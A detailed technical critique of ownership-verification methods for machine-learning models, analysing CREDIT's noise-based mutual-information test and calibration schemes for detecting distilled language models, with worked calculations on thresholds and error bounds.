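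The ceiling also grows with the square of Δ, the greatest distance between two clean embeddings. If Δ is 10 instead of 1, the ceiling for one picture is 686 nats. An owner can't find Δ by testing a sample of pictures, because an untested picture may have an embedding further away. The owner could guarantee Δ ≤ 2B by shrinking every embedding longer than B to length B before adding the noise. Shen and colleagues assume that embeddings have a bounded length, but they don't give the bound or describe such a step.

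Other owners also cannot copy the recommended σ of 0.27, because an embedding's scale is arbitrary. Doubling every number in the embedding doubles Δ, so the same noise gives a ceiling four times as high.

A low ceiling also creates a problem for the estimator. With σ = 0.27 and 1,024 coordinates, two noisy embeddings of the same picture are typically about 12 apart. If Δ = 1, using different pictures adds at most about 1 to the squared distance, while random variation in the noise changes it by around 6. The noise would then mostly determine a picture's nearest neighbours in the defended model's space, and the KSG estimate would be close to zero even for a good copy. A classifier is less affected because its output can depend only on the directions that separate the classes, and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.27.

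If pictures from different classes are 5 apart, the squared distance rises by 25 and the estimator can pick out neighbours from the same class. But the ceiling is then at least 171 nats, far more than the estimator can return. Shen and colleagues' estimate of 2.29 nats for a surrogate therefore suggests either that Δ was well above 1 or that they measured it without this noise.

The ceiling limits the true mutual information, not an estimate of it. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that no estimator is good for every finite data set and that common ones perform poorly in high dimensions.

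### Fresh noise at verification

Theorem 3.1 requires the suspect model's embeddings to be independent of the noise, given the inputs. A surrogate trained on the protected model's noisy outputs still meets this condition if the owner draws new noise for each verification image, because the surrogate's training involved only earlier noise.

The condition can fail if the API always adds the same noise to the same picture, perhaps to give customers repeatable answers. A copier who sent one of the verification pictures could then have trained the surrogate partly on the same noise used in the test. Shen and colleagues avoid this overlap in their experiments by taking the copier's queries from the training pictures and the verification set from the test pictures. In a real dispute, the owner may not know which pictures the copier sent, so fresh noise is safer.

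Drawing Z once and adding it to every embedding would move them all by the same amount and leave the distances between them unchanged, so it would hide nothing about the pictures.

The proof uses only the noise in the owner's half of the comparison, so the owner could serve clean answers to customers, add noise only during verification, and have the same ceiling. Noise in the served answers may affect how well a surrogate learns, but Theorem 3.1 does not depend on how the suspect was trained. The theorem therefore gives no reason to accept the small loss of accuracy that noise causes for customers.

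### How close a model can get to the ceiling

Shen and colleagues also claim that the ceiling is tight, meaning that no lower one would be valid. Their Theorem 3.2 states that for some pair of inputs and some model, the mutual information is at least β − o(1) as β approaches zero, where o(1) is any amount that shrinks to zero. Since β also shrinks to zero, even a model that shares no information satisfies the statement. A useful version would need an error that shrinks faster than β, which their proof doesn't provide.

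The proof in their appendix uses two equally likely inputs with embeddings at −Δ/2 and +Δ/2, and a second model whose output identifies the input it received. It relies on a formula from Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. In this formula, the rate at which mutual information rises with the signal-to-noise ratio, here 1/σ², equals half the minimum mean-square error. The minimum mean-square error is the average squared error of the best possible guess at the clean embedding from the noisy one.

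When the noise is overwhelming, the best guess is the average embedding, and its mean-square error is the variance, Δ²/4. The mutual information is then approximately

½ · (1/σ²) · (Δ²/4) = Δ²/(8σ²) = β/4

So the example reaches a quarter of the ceiling. The appendix's conclusion that the ceiling is tight up to a constant factor is correct but weaker than the claim in the main text. It also applies only to very heavy noise, because two equally likely inputs can never provide more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which is a tenth of the ceiling when β = 6.9.

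The same formula gives a better upper limit. *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019) derives that the minimum mean-square error never increases as the signal gets stronger. It therefore never exceeds its starting value, the total variance V of the clean embeddings, and the mutual information for one picture is at most V/(2σ²). Two embeddings drawn at random have an average squared distance of 2V. No two are more than Δ apart, so V is at most Δ²/2. This gives

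I ≤ Δ²/(4σ²) = β/2

In the example with n = 1, Δ = 1 and σ = 0.27, the true mutual information can't exceed 3.4 nats, although the stated ceiling is 6.9. The lower limit applies to every suspect, including an exact copy of the target model, so no model could reach a threshold above β/2.

### The same ceiling for copies and competitors

The ceiling is the same for a surrogate, a competitor's independent model and the target model. Theorem 3.1 gives no minimum for surrogates and no lower maximum for independent models. Shen and colleagues call the ceiling crucial for telling the two apart, but they support the difference by arguing separately that a surrogate's embeddings resemble those of the model it imitates, while an independent model's typically do not.

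They also write that the noise keeps the mutual information with an independent model negligible. More noise does lower it, but the defended model still has to work. For the defended ResNet, with its 94.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Fano's inequality implies that the noisy embeddings contain at least

ln 10 − h(0.0533) − 0.0533 · ln 9 ≈ 1.98 nats

about the class of the picture. An accurate rival's embeddings contain the class too, which is why such a rival must share at least 1.7 nats with the defended model. The owner can't remove this shared information with noise without also making the defended model less accurate.

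To distinguish a copy from a good competitor, the owner therefore needs details that go beyond the class and survive the noise. The ceiling limits how many can survive. With Δ = 1 and σ = 0.27, no model can share more than 3.4 nats with the protected model, so even a perfect copy could share at most about 1.7 nats more than such a competitor. Less noise would allow a larger difference between the two, but would also raise the ceiling.

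### Choosing the amount of noise

Shen and colleagues choose σ by trying a range of values and minimising a weighted sum of two costs. The first is meant to represent the loss of usefulness. It treats the embeddings as Gaussian and calculates how much the noise increases their entropy:

ΔH_util = ½ · Σᵢ ln(1 + σ²/vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the variance of the clean embeddings along the i-th of d perpendicular directions. The sum is a doubtful stand-in for accuracy because directions in which the embeddings hardly vary dominate it. At σ = 0.27, a direction with variance 1 adds 0.035 nats, while one with variance 0.0001 adds 3.3 nats, even though noise in the second direction may not affect the classifier at all. The sum is infinite if the embeddings don't vary in some direction.

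The second cost is the verification entropy, the uncertainty about the test's verdict when the truth about the suspect is known. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the limits on the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection, and both kinds of suspect are equally likely, the cost is

H_ver = ½ · h(γ₁) + ½ · h(γ₂)

where h is the two-outcome entropy from Fano's inequality. Shen and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how this cost depends on σ. In the main text, they state that it falls as the noise grows, and their slides repeat this. More noise then makes verification better and the model less useful, so the owner has to find a compromise. But in the appendix they set the verification entropy to zero at σ = 0, on the grounds that the test is perfectly accurate without noise, and describe any increase as a loss caused by the noise. If that were right, both costs would be zero without noise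 and neither could go lower, so the best choice would be to add none. The ceiling would then be infinite.

Another problem with using entropy here is that it measures how predictable the verdict is, not whether it is correct. A test that accuses every suspect has a verification entropy of zero, the same as a perfect test. Similarly, γ₁ = 1 guarantees nothing, but h(γ₁) is then zero, which the procedure treats as ideal. An owner would do better to minimise the error probabilities themselves.

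Shen and colleagues report that as σ rises, their limit on false alarms rises and their limit on missed detections falls. They consider values between 0.25 and 0.45 acceptable and find the optimum at 0.27. For n = 1 and Δ = 1, the ceiling falls from 8.0 to 2.5 nats over this range. The optimum depends on how the owner weighs false alarms against missed detections, and Shen and colleagues don't give the weights they used.

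### Asking the same question repeatedly

A copier can try to remove the noise by sending the same picture many times and averaging the answers. Averaging m noisy copies of an embedding divides the noise variance by m. In the privacy literature, Bun and Steinke prove that the limits on what someone can learn add up over repeated answers. With Δ = 1 and σ = 0.27, the limit for a picture rises from 6.9 nats after one answer to 69 nats after ten.

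Shen and colleagues tested the attack with a fixed total number of queries, so a copier who repeated each query had to use fewer distinct inputs.

| Times the copier sent each input | Distinct inputs, as a ratio | Accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 73.0% |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 51.3% |
| 4 | 0.0250 | 28.3% |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 17.2% |

They conclude that averaging is inefficient and economically impractical. The results show that a copier with a fixed budget should use varied inputs, but not how much averaging helps, because they include no comparison with a surrogate trained on the same small set of inputs without repetition.

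With ten times as many queries, the copier could also keep all the original inputs and average ten answers for each. The surrogate would then learn from the same variety of inputs that gave 73% accuracy, but with less noisy answers, so it should be at least about as accurate. Whether this is practical depends on the price of queries. Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service for as little as $30, and an attack costing ten times as much would still be cheap compared with developing the original.

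Even successful averaging would not invalidate the ceiling, since the owner can draw new noise for verification. Averaging might help the owner, because a surrogate trained on cleaner answers is likely to resemble the target more closely and so score higher.

The low-accuracy surrogates in the table may be harder to detect. If the ratio of 0.1 refers to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, every copier in the table made 5,000 queries, including the one whose surrogate reached only 17.2% accuracy. With the query budget set to 5,000, CREDIT's claim covers that surrogate too, even though it learned very little from the original. Shen and colleagues report only the accuracy of these surrogates, not their mutual information with the defended model or whether the test detected them.

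## How the threshold is set

The ceiling β is the same for every suspect, so an owner also needs a threshold τ, somewhere between zero and β, to tell surrogates from independent models. Shen and colleagues calculate τ with a formula and don't train any example models to find it:

τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (η · d · |V|))]

Q is the query budget, d is the number of coordinates in an embedding, and |V| is the number of inputs in the verification set. The owner picks the constants ρ and η, both between 0 and 1. The exponential lies between 0 and 1, so τ lies between β(1 − ρ) and β. It is close to β(1 − ρ) when Q is small compared with d · |V|, and approaches β as Q grows.

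Shen and colleagues give a reason for each measurable quantity's effect on the threshold. They argue that the threshold should rise with Q because a copier who makes more queries gets a surrogate closer to the original. They also argue that a larger verification set and a longer embedding make the estimate of mutual information more accurate, so a lower threshold is enough. They give no reason for any particular value of ρ or η.

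### A worked example

Shen and colleagues use d = 1,024 and |V| = 1,000 in their implementation, with Q = 5,000 as their example of a query budget. They don't report ρ or η. For illustration, take β = 4 nats and η = 0.5. The fraction in the exponent is then

5,000 · 4 / (0.5 · 1,024 · 1,000) ≈ 0.039

and the exponential is about 0.96. The thresholds for three values of ρ, in nats, are:

| ρ | τ with Q = 5,000 | τ with Q = 50,000 |
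|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 2.11 |

If the exponential were exactly 1, the threshold for ρ = 0.5 would be 2.00. The query budget, the embedding length, the verification set and η together add only 0.08 to that, whereas lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 0.77. A tenfold increase in Q also has less effect than this change in ρ. The constant η matters only when it is very small. At ρ = 0.5 and Q = 5,000, the threshold is 2.04 for η = 1 and 3.72 for η = 0.01.

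So at these settings, the verdict depends largely on ρ. The surrogate for which Shen and colleagues report 2.29 nats would count as independent at ρ = 0.3 and as a copy at 0.5 or 0.7. An honest rival's accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, which shares at least 1.7 nats with the defended model, would count as a copy at ρ = 0.7 but could count as independent at 0.5. Only the independent model with 0.05 nats would count as independent at all three values.

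Shen and colleagues write that choosing the noise level σ uniquely determines both β and τ, but it determines τ only if ρ and η are already fixed. An owner who sees the score first could pick a ρ that gives the verdict they want, so the accused party has good reason to insist that both constants be fixed in advance.

Some values of ρ also make the test useless. The true mutual information for one picture can't exceed β/2, even for an exact copy. If ρ is 0.5 or less, the formula gives a threshold above β/2 whatever the other quantities are, so a verifier with an accurate estimator would clear every suspect. With β = 4, the maximum is 2 nats. Setting ρ = 0.7 puts the threshold safely below that at 5,000 queries, but at 50,000 queries the threshold rises to 2.11, which no copy can reach. The estimate for the reported surrogate, 2.29 nats, is also above 2, so if it is accurate and includes the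 noise, β was at least 4.6 in that experiment.

### Whether the formula follows from anything

Shen and colleagues introduce the formula as a definition and support it with what they call intuition. They don't derive the exponential from a model of how surrogates learn, or show that this τ makes fewer errors than another. Their reasons would fit many other formulas equally well. For example,

τ = β · [1 − ρ / (1 + Qβ / (η · d · |V|))]

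moves in the same direction with Q, d and |V| and has the same two end points. In the example with ρ = 0.5, it gives 2.08 nats at 5,000 queries, the same as their formula after rounding, and 2.56 at 50,000. A suspect with 2.6 nats would be a copy under this formula and independent under theirs, if the owner had set Q to 50,000. Their proof of the error limits doesn't favour either, since it only needs τ to lie between the average scores of independent models and surrogates.

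The exponent has a natural reading that Shen and colleagues don't offer. Each noisy embedding carries at most β nats about its input, so Q embeddings of independent inputs carry at most Qβ nats. The defended model's embeddings of the verification set contain d · |V| numbers in total. The fraction therefore compares the information available to the copier with the size of the test. But this doesn't explain why the fraction should appear in an exponent, or how many nats a surrogate that absorbed that much information would share with the defended model on new pictures.

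The argument about d is also hard to accept, since nearest-neighbour estimates usually get worse in high dimensions. Appending 1,024 zeros to every embedding adds no information, yet it doubles d and lowers the threshold from 2.08 to 2.04 nats in the example.

The argument about |V| is more reasonable. A larger sample reduces random error, so an owner can accept a smaller gap between the threshold and the scores of innocent models. As the sample grows, the threshold in most statistical tests moves towards the typical innocent score, but CREDIT's moves towards β(1 − ρ). That value reflects innocent models only if the owner used information about them to choose ρ.

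### Surrogates made with at least Q queries

Shen and colleagues are inconsistent about which surrogates the threshold covers. They treat Q as a minimum number of queries in their deployment advice, but when they describe the hypothesis test, they define a surrogate as a model trained with *at most* Q queries.

The formula makes sense only if Q is a minimum. Raising a minimum removes the weakest copies from the claim, which can justify a higher threshold. If Q were a maximum, the claim would include the weakest copies however high the owner set Q, so there would be no reason to raise the threshold with it. An owner who sets Q to 50,000 with ρ = 0.5 gets a threshold of 2.65 nats and would not identify the surrogate with 2.29 nats as a copy, which is acceptable if its maker asked only 5,000 questions.

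The claim is true, though, only if every surrogate trained with at least Q queries scores above τ. The formula can't ensure this, because how much a copier learns from 5,000 answers depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as the difficulty of the task, the choice of inputs and the design of the surrogate. In Shen and colleagues' test of repeated queries, the accuracy of surrogates made with the same total budget ranged from 17% to 73%. They don't report how a surrogate's mutual information changes with the number of queries, which an owner would need to know to turn Q into a threshold.

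### Thresholds from innocent models

The usual alternative, called calibration, is to score models known not to be copies and set the threshold far enough above their scores to meet a stated false-alarm rate. That rate applies to new suspect models only if they resemble the models used for calibration.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, calibrate a test for language models called PROSE. They call the trait it detects a fingerprint, but it is a watermark in the sense used here because the owner deliberately trains it into the model. The owner picks a subject, such as school mathematics problems, and a small private set of sentence structures, then fine-tunes the model to end its answers in that subject with one of those structures. "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" have different wording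 but the same structure, in which a calculation leads to a result with a numerical value.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject. A program extracts the final sentence of each answer, and an automated judge decides whether that sentence has one of the private structures. The score S is the number of matches.

An innocent model may produce a match by accident, so the owner needs to know how often this happens. Sun and colleagues put 100 mathematics questions to each of three language models without the watermark, two from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. None of the 300 answers matched. But a model with a small accidental rate could easily produce no matches in 100 answers, so they don't take the rate to be zero. They look for the highest rate p that would still give no matches with a probability of 5%:

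(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0295

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. They calculate it for each model separately, because pooling the answers would assume that all three models have the same accidental rate. Pooling would have given a bound of about 1%.

At a rate of 2.95%, an innocent model gives about 3 matches in 100 answers on average. The threshold has to be higher, to allow for bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent results is likely to stray from its average, and for M questions and a false-alarm limit of α it gives

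τ = M · p + √( (M/2) · ln(1/α) )

With M = 100 and α = 0.001, this is 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.54, which Sun and colleagues round up to 22. They accept 22 matches as enough in the appendix but require more than 22 in the main text.

Most of this threshold comes from the second term. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound when matches are rare, and an exact binomial calculation with the same assumptions would require only 10 matches. The higher threshold is useful if the accidental rate is higher than estimated. Even an innocent model that matched 10% of the time would reach 22 matches in only about 0.03% of tests. Asking more questions would bring the threshold closer to the accidental rate. With the same p and α, an owner who asked 1,000 questions would need 89 matches, or about 9% instead of 22%.

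The watermarked models give 96 to 100 matches in ordinary use, far above the threshold. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 of the watermarked model's answers, only 50 of them to mathematics problems, and it gave 57 matches. When none of the 1,000 answers were about mathematics, the copy didn't pass the test. The calibration limits only false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee that a copy will be caught.

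### Three models and all the others

The 0.1% limit assumes that the results for different questions are at least roughly independent and that the accidental rate of an innocent suspect model does not exceed 2.95%. The 95% confidence in that rate is much weaker than the 0.1% limit might suggest. To keep the total risk to 0.1%, divided equally between a wrong estimate of the rate and bad luck in the test, the owner would need a threshold of 27.

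A more serious difficulty is that the estimate describes three particular models. Asking each of them 100 questions gives good information about those three, but little about a fourth. Suppose that some innocent models had a habit of ending answers with one of the private structures. Sun and colleagues base the structures on natural ways to state a conclusion, so a company that fine-tunes a mathematics tutor in a consistent style could produce one by accident in most of its answers. If three models drawn at random don't have the habit, the same 95% calculation allows up to 63% of innocent models to have it:

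1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The true figure is probably much smaller, since the owner can choose an unusual combination of structures and test them on many models. But the reported absence of false alarms doesn't support this, because the three innocent models in that test were the same base models Sun and colleagues used for calibration.

### Ranking a suspect among shadow models

An owner can get more innocent models by training them. In *Poster*, a preliminary study of language-model distillation, Chen and Du (2026) train 100 stand-ins, called shadow models, of which 50 copy the teacher and 50 don't. The teacher is a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and the suspects and shadows all start from the same Llama model with 3 billion. The distilled shadows learn to reproduce the teacher's step-by-step reasoning on questions from a set of 500, while the independent shadows learn reference answers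 to the same kind of questions. Each shadow trains on a random half of the set.

The test measures how well a model predicts the teacher's reasoning, word by word.

1. For each question, give the model the teacher's reasoning up to each point and record the log-probability it assigns to the next token (a word or part of a word). Average these over the whole text.
2. Fit one bell curve to the averages of the distilled shadows on this question and another to those of the independent shadows.
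3. Calculate the logarithm of the suspect's probability density under the first curve divided by its density under the second. A positive number means that the suspect looks more like a distilled model on this question.
4. Add up the numbers for all 500 questions to get the suspect's score, Λ.

A single question separates distilled from independent models poorly, with an AUC of only 0.67. For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to centres about 0.63 standard deviations apart. If the questions were statistically independent, summing the scores from 500 of them would increase the separation to about 14 standard deviations. They probably aren't, because a model's style affects all of its answers, but the total scores of the 50 distilled and 50 independent shadow models don't overlap.

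The threshold comes from a ranking. With M independent shadows, the p-value, which estimates how often an innocent model would score at least as high as the suspect, is

p = (1 + number of independent shadows with a score of at least Λ) / (M + 1)

If the suspect scores higher than all 50 independent shadows, p is 1/51, or just under 0.02. An innocent suspect made in the same way as the shadows is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 51 chance of coming first. *Conformal prediction*, which *CertDW* (2025) applies to dataset ownership, relies on the same kind of ranking.

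Unlike the count in PROSE, this ranking doesn't require the 500 questions to be independent. If a model's style shifts all its answers in the same direction, the same happens in the shadow models, and their total scores spread out accordingly. But the ranking needs many models. A false-alarm limit of 0.1%, which Sun and colleagues use, would require 1,000 independent shadow models.

Chen and Du also report a measured false-positive rate, which falls from 20% with 5 shadows to 2% with 50. They test each independent shadow against a threshold set at the highest score among the others. The highest-scoring shadow always exceeds its threshold, so one of the M shadows is always a false positive, and every reported rate equals 1/M. These rates follow from the procedure and are not evidence about how other innocent models behave.

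### What the shadows leave out

The ranking is valid for innocent suspects made in the same way as the independent shadows. Chen and Du acknowledge that their test assumes the suspect's maker used the same training procedure and that the test questions come from the suspect's training data. The second assumption could hold if the teacher's owner logged the suspected copier's queries, but the owner will rarely know what training procedure the suspect's maker used.

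The difference in training material probably matters more. The independent shadows learn from reference answers and the distilled ones from the teacher's reasoning, so the two groups may differ both in whether they copied this teacher and in whether they learned to write this kind of step-by-step reasoning at all. An honest company could train its model on reasoning written by its own staff. That model might predict the teacher's reasoning better than all 50 independent shadows, which would give it a p-value of 0.02. To test this, Chen and Du would need a third group of shadows that learned reasoning from other sources.

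The distilled shadows matter too, although they don't appear in the formula for p. Chen and Du trained some suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. These suspects scored in the gap between the two groups, below ordinary copies, and scored lower still when a different model, Mistral, wrote the paraphrases. The test still flagged them all at a 5% limit, with 20 shadows in each group. Any score in the gap counts as evidence of copying because it is higher than every independent shadow's score, even if neither group contains a model like the suspect. A model trained on someone else's reasoning, rather than the teacher's, could also score in this gap.

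### A margin between possible teachers

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing a suspect model with an earlier version of itself and with several possible teachers. The earlier version, such as the base model its maker started from, accounts for abilities the suspect already had. Each teacher's score is how much better the suspect predicts that teacher's answers than the earlier version does, measured in average log-probability per token.

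Suppose the suspect improves over its earlier version by 0.30 on teacher A's answers and by 0.10 on those of teacher B, its second-best match. The margin is the difference, 0.20. It should be large if the suspect learned from one of the candidate teachers and small if its true teacher is not among them, so the detector compares the margin with a threshold.

Rawat and colleagues use two statistical tests, only one of which assesses whether a suspect model was copied. The other, an exact binomial test, checks whether they have identified the right teacher when they already know it is among the candidates. With four candidates, each would come first on a quarter of the questions if the ranking were random. For the 19 copies that the researchers trained themselves, the probability of the true teacher coming first as often as it did by chance was between 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹ and 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹. The smaller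 figure is (1/4)^200, the probability that a given candidate comes first on all 200 questions by chance.

These tiny numbers rule out only a random ranking, and an innocent model's ranking isn't random. If its makers trained it on text that happens to resemble teacher A's answers, A could come first nearly every time and the model would look guilty. Rawat and colleagues recognise that with about 200 questions, even a negligible margin can be statistically significant in a model that was never distilled. For detection, they therefore test whether the margin is significantly above a calibrated threshold, using a t-test or, when the differences don't follow a bell curve, Wilcoxon's rank-based test. They correct the result for having picked the best of several candidates, and accuse a model only if two sets of questions point to the same teacher.

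Each of the 19 copies serves in calibration as a guilty example when its true teacher is among the candidates, and as an innocent one when that teacher is removed, since it didn't learn from any of the remaining teachers. Testing each copy both ways on two sets of questions gives 76 cases. A threshold of 0.067 classifies the most cases correctly, 65 of the 76 (85.5%). When the same threshold is applied to seven publicly available models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it classifies only 15 of 28 cases correctly (53.6%), little better than chance.

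To find out why, Rawat and colleagues repeatedly left some models out of the calibration, set a new threshold using the remaining models, and tested it on the ones left out. They chose each threshold to maximise F1, a measure that balances catching copies against avoiding wrong accusations.

| Left out of the calibration | Correct by margin | False accusations by the full test |
|---|---|---|
| All copies built on one base model | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
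| All copies of one teacher | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |

The size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Teachers that write out long reasoning leave a strong trace in their copies, while the Llama teacher, which doesn't, leaves a faint one. Even with all three teachers in the calibration, the full test detected only one of the seven Llama copies. If the calibration includes the Llama copies but omits one of the reasoning teachers, the threshold can be too low, and the test then attributes the omitted teacher's copies to another teacher. This happened with four of the six copies of GPT-OSS-120B when it was missing from both the calibration and the candidates. Rawat and colleagues call their explanation suggestive because they had only three teachers.

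The threshold worked much better on the DeepSeek-R1 copies when it was calibrated on six of the seven and tested on the remaining one. The margin was then correct in 26 of 28 cases, and the full test detected six of the seven copies with no false accusations. The missed copy, s1.1-32B, had a margin of 0.105 on one set of questions, below the new threshold of 0.176 but above the earlier one of 0.067.

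An owner can train copies of their own model, so the calibration can include their own teacher. But this doesn't prevent the false accusations in the second row of the table. Those models had learned from a different teacher that the calibration didn't include, and they were innocent of copying any of the remaining candidates. An owner can't know every source from which competitors might have learned. Even the better result, 0 false accusations among 19, is compatible with a true rate of up to 14.6% by the same calculation that Sun and colleagues use, assuming the 19 copies are a random sample of innocent models. All 19 learned from some teacher, so they also don't show how often the test would accuse a model trained without one.

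### Calibrating CREDIT

An owner could also set CREDIT's threshold by calibration. They would train 50 classifiers for the same task as the target model, without using the target's answers, and measure the mutual information between each classifier and the defended model. Using the highest of the 50 values as the threshold would limit false alarms to about 2% for further models made in the same way. Shen and colleagues want to avoid training so many example models, which would take considerable compute for a large network but little for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

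The result would also show which values of ρ are usable. In the earlier example with β = 4, η = 0.5 and Q = 5,000, suppose the highest score among the 50 innocent classifiers is 1.8 nats. The threshold must be at least 1.8 so that none of them exceeds it, and below 2 so that a copy can, which means ρ has to lie between about 0.52 and 0.57. An owner who has made these measurements can set the threshold directly from the scores, without the formula. They would still have to train and measure some surrogates to find out whether a real copy would score above 1.8 nats.

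## The error guarantee, premise by premise

CREDIT compares an estimate, Î, with the threshold τ, and an estimate from a limited number of pictures varies by chance. Another 1,000 pictures would give the same suspect a slightly different score, perhaps on the other side of the threshold. Shen and colleagues limit the chance of a wrong verdict in their Theorem 3.4. With n for the number of verification inputs (the |V| of the threshold formula), the two limits are:

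- False alarm: if h is independent, Pr[ Î > τ ] ≤ γ₁ = exp(−2nτ² / C²).
- Missed detection: if h is a surrogate, Pr[ Î ≤ τ ] ≤ γ₂ = exp(−2n(I − τ)² / C²).

Here I is the surrogate's mutual information with the defended model, and C depends on how much a single picture can change the estimate. Shen and colleagues conclude that an owner can reduce both errors below any desired level by using more pictures.

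### McDiarmid's inequality

The proof uses an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. It applies to any result computed from n independent random inputs. Suppose that replacing the i-th input changes the result by at most cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. Then the chance that the result exceeds its own average by t or more is at most

exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) )

The same limit applies to the chance that the result falls short by t or more. The limit holds because, if someone learns the inputs one at a time and revises a forecast of the result after each, no single input can change the forecast by much and the revisions average out to zero. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore unlikely.

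In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, one toss changes the share of heads by at most 0.001, so the squares of these maximum changes sum to 1,000 · 0.001² = 0.001. The chance of getting at least 55% heads is then at most exp(−2 · 0.05² / 0.001) = e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The true chance is about 0.09%. The bound is nearly eight times higher because the inequality uses only the largest change each toss can make.

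In CREDIT, the inputs are the verification pictures with their noise, and the result is Î. Shen and colleagues argue that replacing one picture changes Î by at most C/n, where

C = 2(2k + 1) · ln n

and k is the number of neighbours in the KSG estimator. The sum of the squares is then n · (C/n)² = C²/n, which gives the formulas in the theorem. The distance t is the gap between a model's average score and the threshold.

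The proof has four premises:

- The verification pictures are independent of one another.
- No single picture can change the estimate by more than C/n.
- An independent model's average score is below τ, and close to zero.
- A surrogate's average score is above τ.

Shen and colleagues choose the verification images at random from the test set, which makes them close enough to independent. An owner who used neighbouring frames from one video, or kept only the images on which the two models looked alike, would break this premise. The accused party could reasonably ask that someone neutral choose the images.

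The proof also assumes that embeddings have bounded length. This is false for the defended model, because Gaussian noise has no maximum. The proof is unaffected because its later steps never use the bound.

### The limits for 1,000 pictures

Suppose for now that C is correct. With k = 3 and n = 1,000, it is 14 · 6.91 ≈ 96.7. Take an average score of 0 for an independent model, as the proof does, and 2.29 nats for a surrogate, the value that Shen and colleagues measured. A threshold midway between them, at 1.145 nats, treats both errors equally:

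γ₁ = γ₂ = exp(−2 · 1,000 · 1.145² / 96.7²) ≈ 0.76

Shen and colleagues don't give this calculation, which simply puts their reported values into their formula. A limit of 76% is worse than useless as a guarantee, since an owner who tossed a coin would be wrong only 50% of the time. More pictures help, though C also grows with n. The same calculation for larger verification sets gives:

| Verification pictures | Limit on each error |
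|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 21% |
| 22,500 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 0.3% |

CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, less than half of the 22,500 that a 5% limit requires. An owner could reach 22,500 by drawing images with repetition, but the suspect model would give every repeat of an image the same embedding. The KSG estimator assumes continuous quantities, for which exact repeats practically never occur.

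The limit also depends heavily on k. With 1,000 pictures and the same scores, it is 22% for k = 1 and 97% for k = 10, although Shen and colleagues found that k hardly affects the scores.

These values are hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' plot of the two limits against the noise level σ. In their conference slides, they describe both limits as "low and balanced" for σ between 0.25 and 0.45. For γ₁ to be 5% with k = 3 and 1,000 pictures, τ must be at least 3.7 nats. For γ₂ to be 5% as well, the surrogate's average score must be 3.7 nats above τ, or about 7.5. The estimator can't return more than about 6 nats for 1,000 pictures. Even if a surrogate always scored 6, both limits would be about 15%.

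Low limits therefore require different values in the formula. Shen and colleagues may have used a smaller C. When they derive the verification entropy, they describe C as "a bound on the range of the score function", which differs from the constant in the proof. With scores of 0 and 2.29, C would have to be below 30 for both limits to be 5%. They may instead have used a true mutual information far above anything the estimator can return.

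### How cautious the bound is

The theorem's γ₁ and γ₂ are upper limits, and the actual error rates may be much lower. McDiarmid's inequality must hold for the worst possible data, while real scores vary little. In Shen and colleagues' repeated trials, an independent model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 nats. If each trial used new pictures, a threshold of 1.145 nats is nearly 400 standard deviations above those scores.

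Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, found similarly little variation with artificial data. They generated pairs of Gaussian quantities whose mutual information they could calculate exactly, then applied the KSG estimator to 30 independent data sets. In one setting, with four numbers in each quantity and k = 5, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.056 nats for 250 examples and 0.008 nats for 8,000.

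So chance variation between verification sets is probably a minor problem, and CREDIT separated surrogates from independent models without error in its published tests. But an owner who uses this evidence is relying on measurements, as with other fingerprints, rather than on the certificate.

### How many terms one picture affects

The KSG estimate averages one term per verification picture. Replacing a picture changes its own term and the terms of any pictures that counted it as a neighbour. Shen and colleagues say that at most k other pictures can count a given picture as a neighbour in each model's embedding space, so at most 2k + 1 terms change. They allow each term to change by up to 2 ln n, which gives their C.

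The estimator uses the k nearest neighbours only to set a radius in the joint space. It then counts every picture within that radius in each separate space, usually finding many more than k, so the limit of k is wrong.

Each time one picture counts another in the suspect model's space, one count is made and one is received. So on average, a picture is counted as often as it counts others.

For unrelated models, this number is easy to estimate. If a share q of the pictures lies within the radius in each space, about q² · n of them lie within it in both. The estimator sets the radius so that this is about k, so the count in each space is

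q · n ≈ √(kn) = √3,000 ≈ 55

On average, then, 55 other pictures count a given picture, where the proof allows at most 3.

The problem also affects surrogates. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, a score of 2.29 nats requires an average count of at least 15 across the two spaces. An average of 3 or less would give a score above 5.3 nats.

Even with true nearest neighbours, one picture can be among the k nearest neighbours of more than k others. For example, when k is 1, a picture at the centre of a square is the nearest neighbour of all four pictures at its corners. *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal* (2017) gives the correct limit as k times a constant that depends on the number of dimensions.

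### Whether another constant would work

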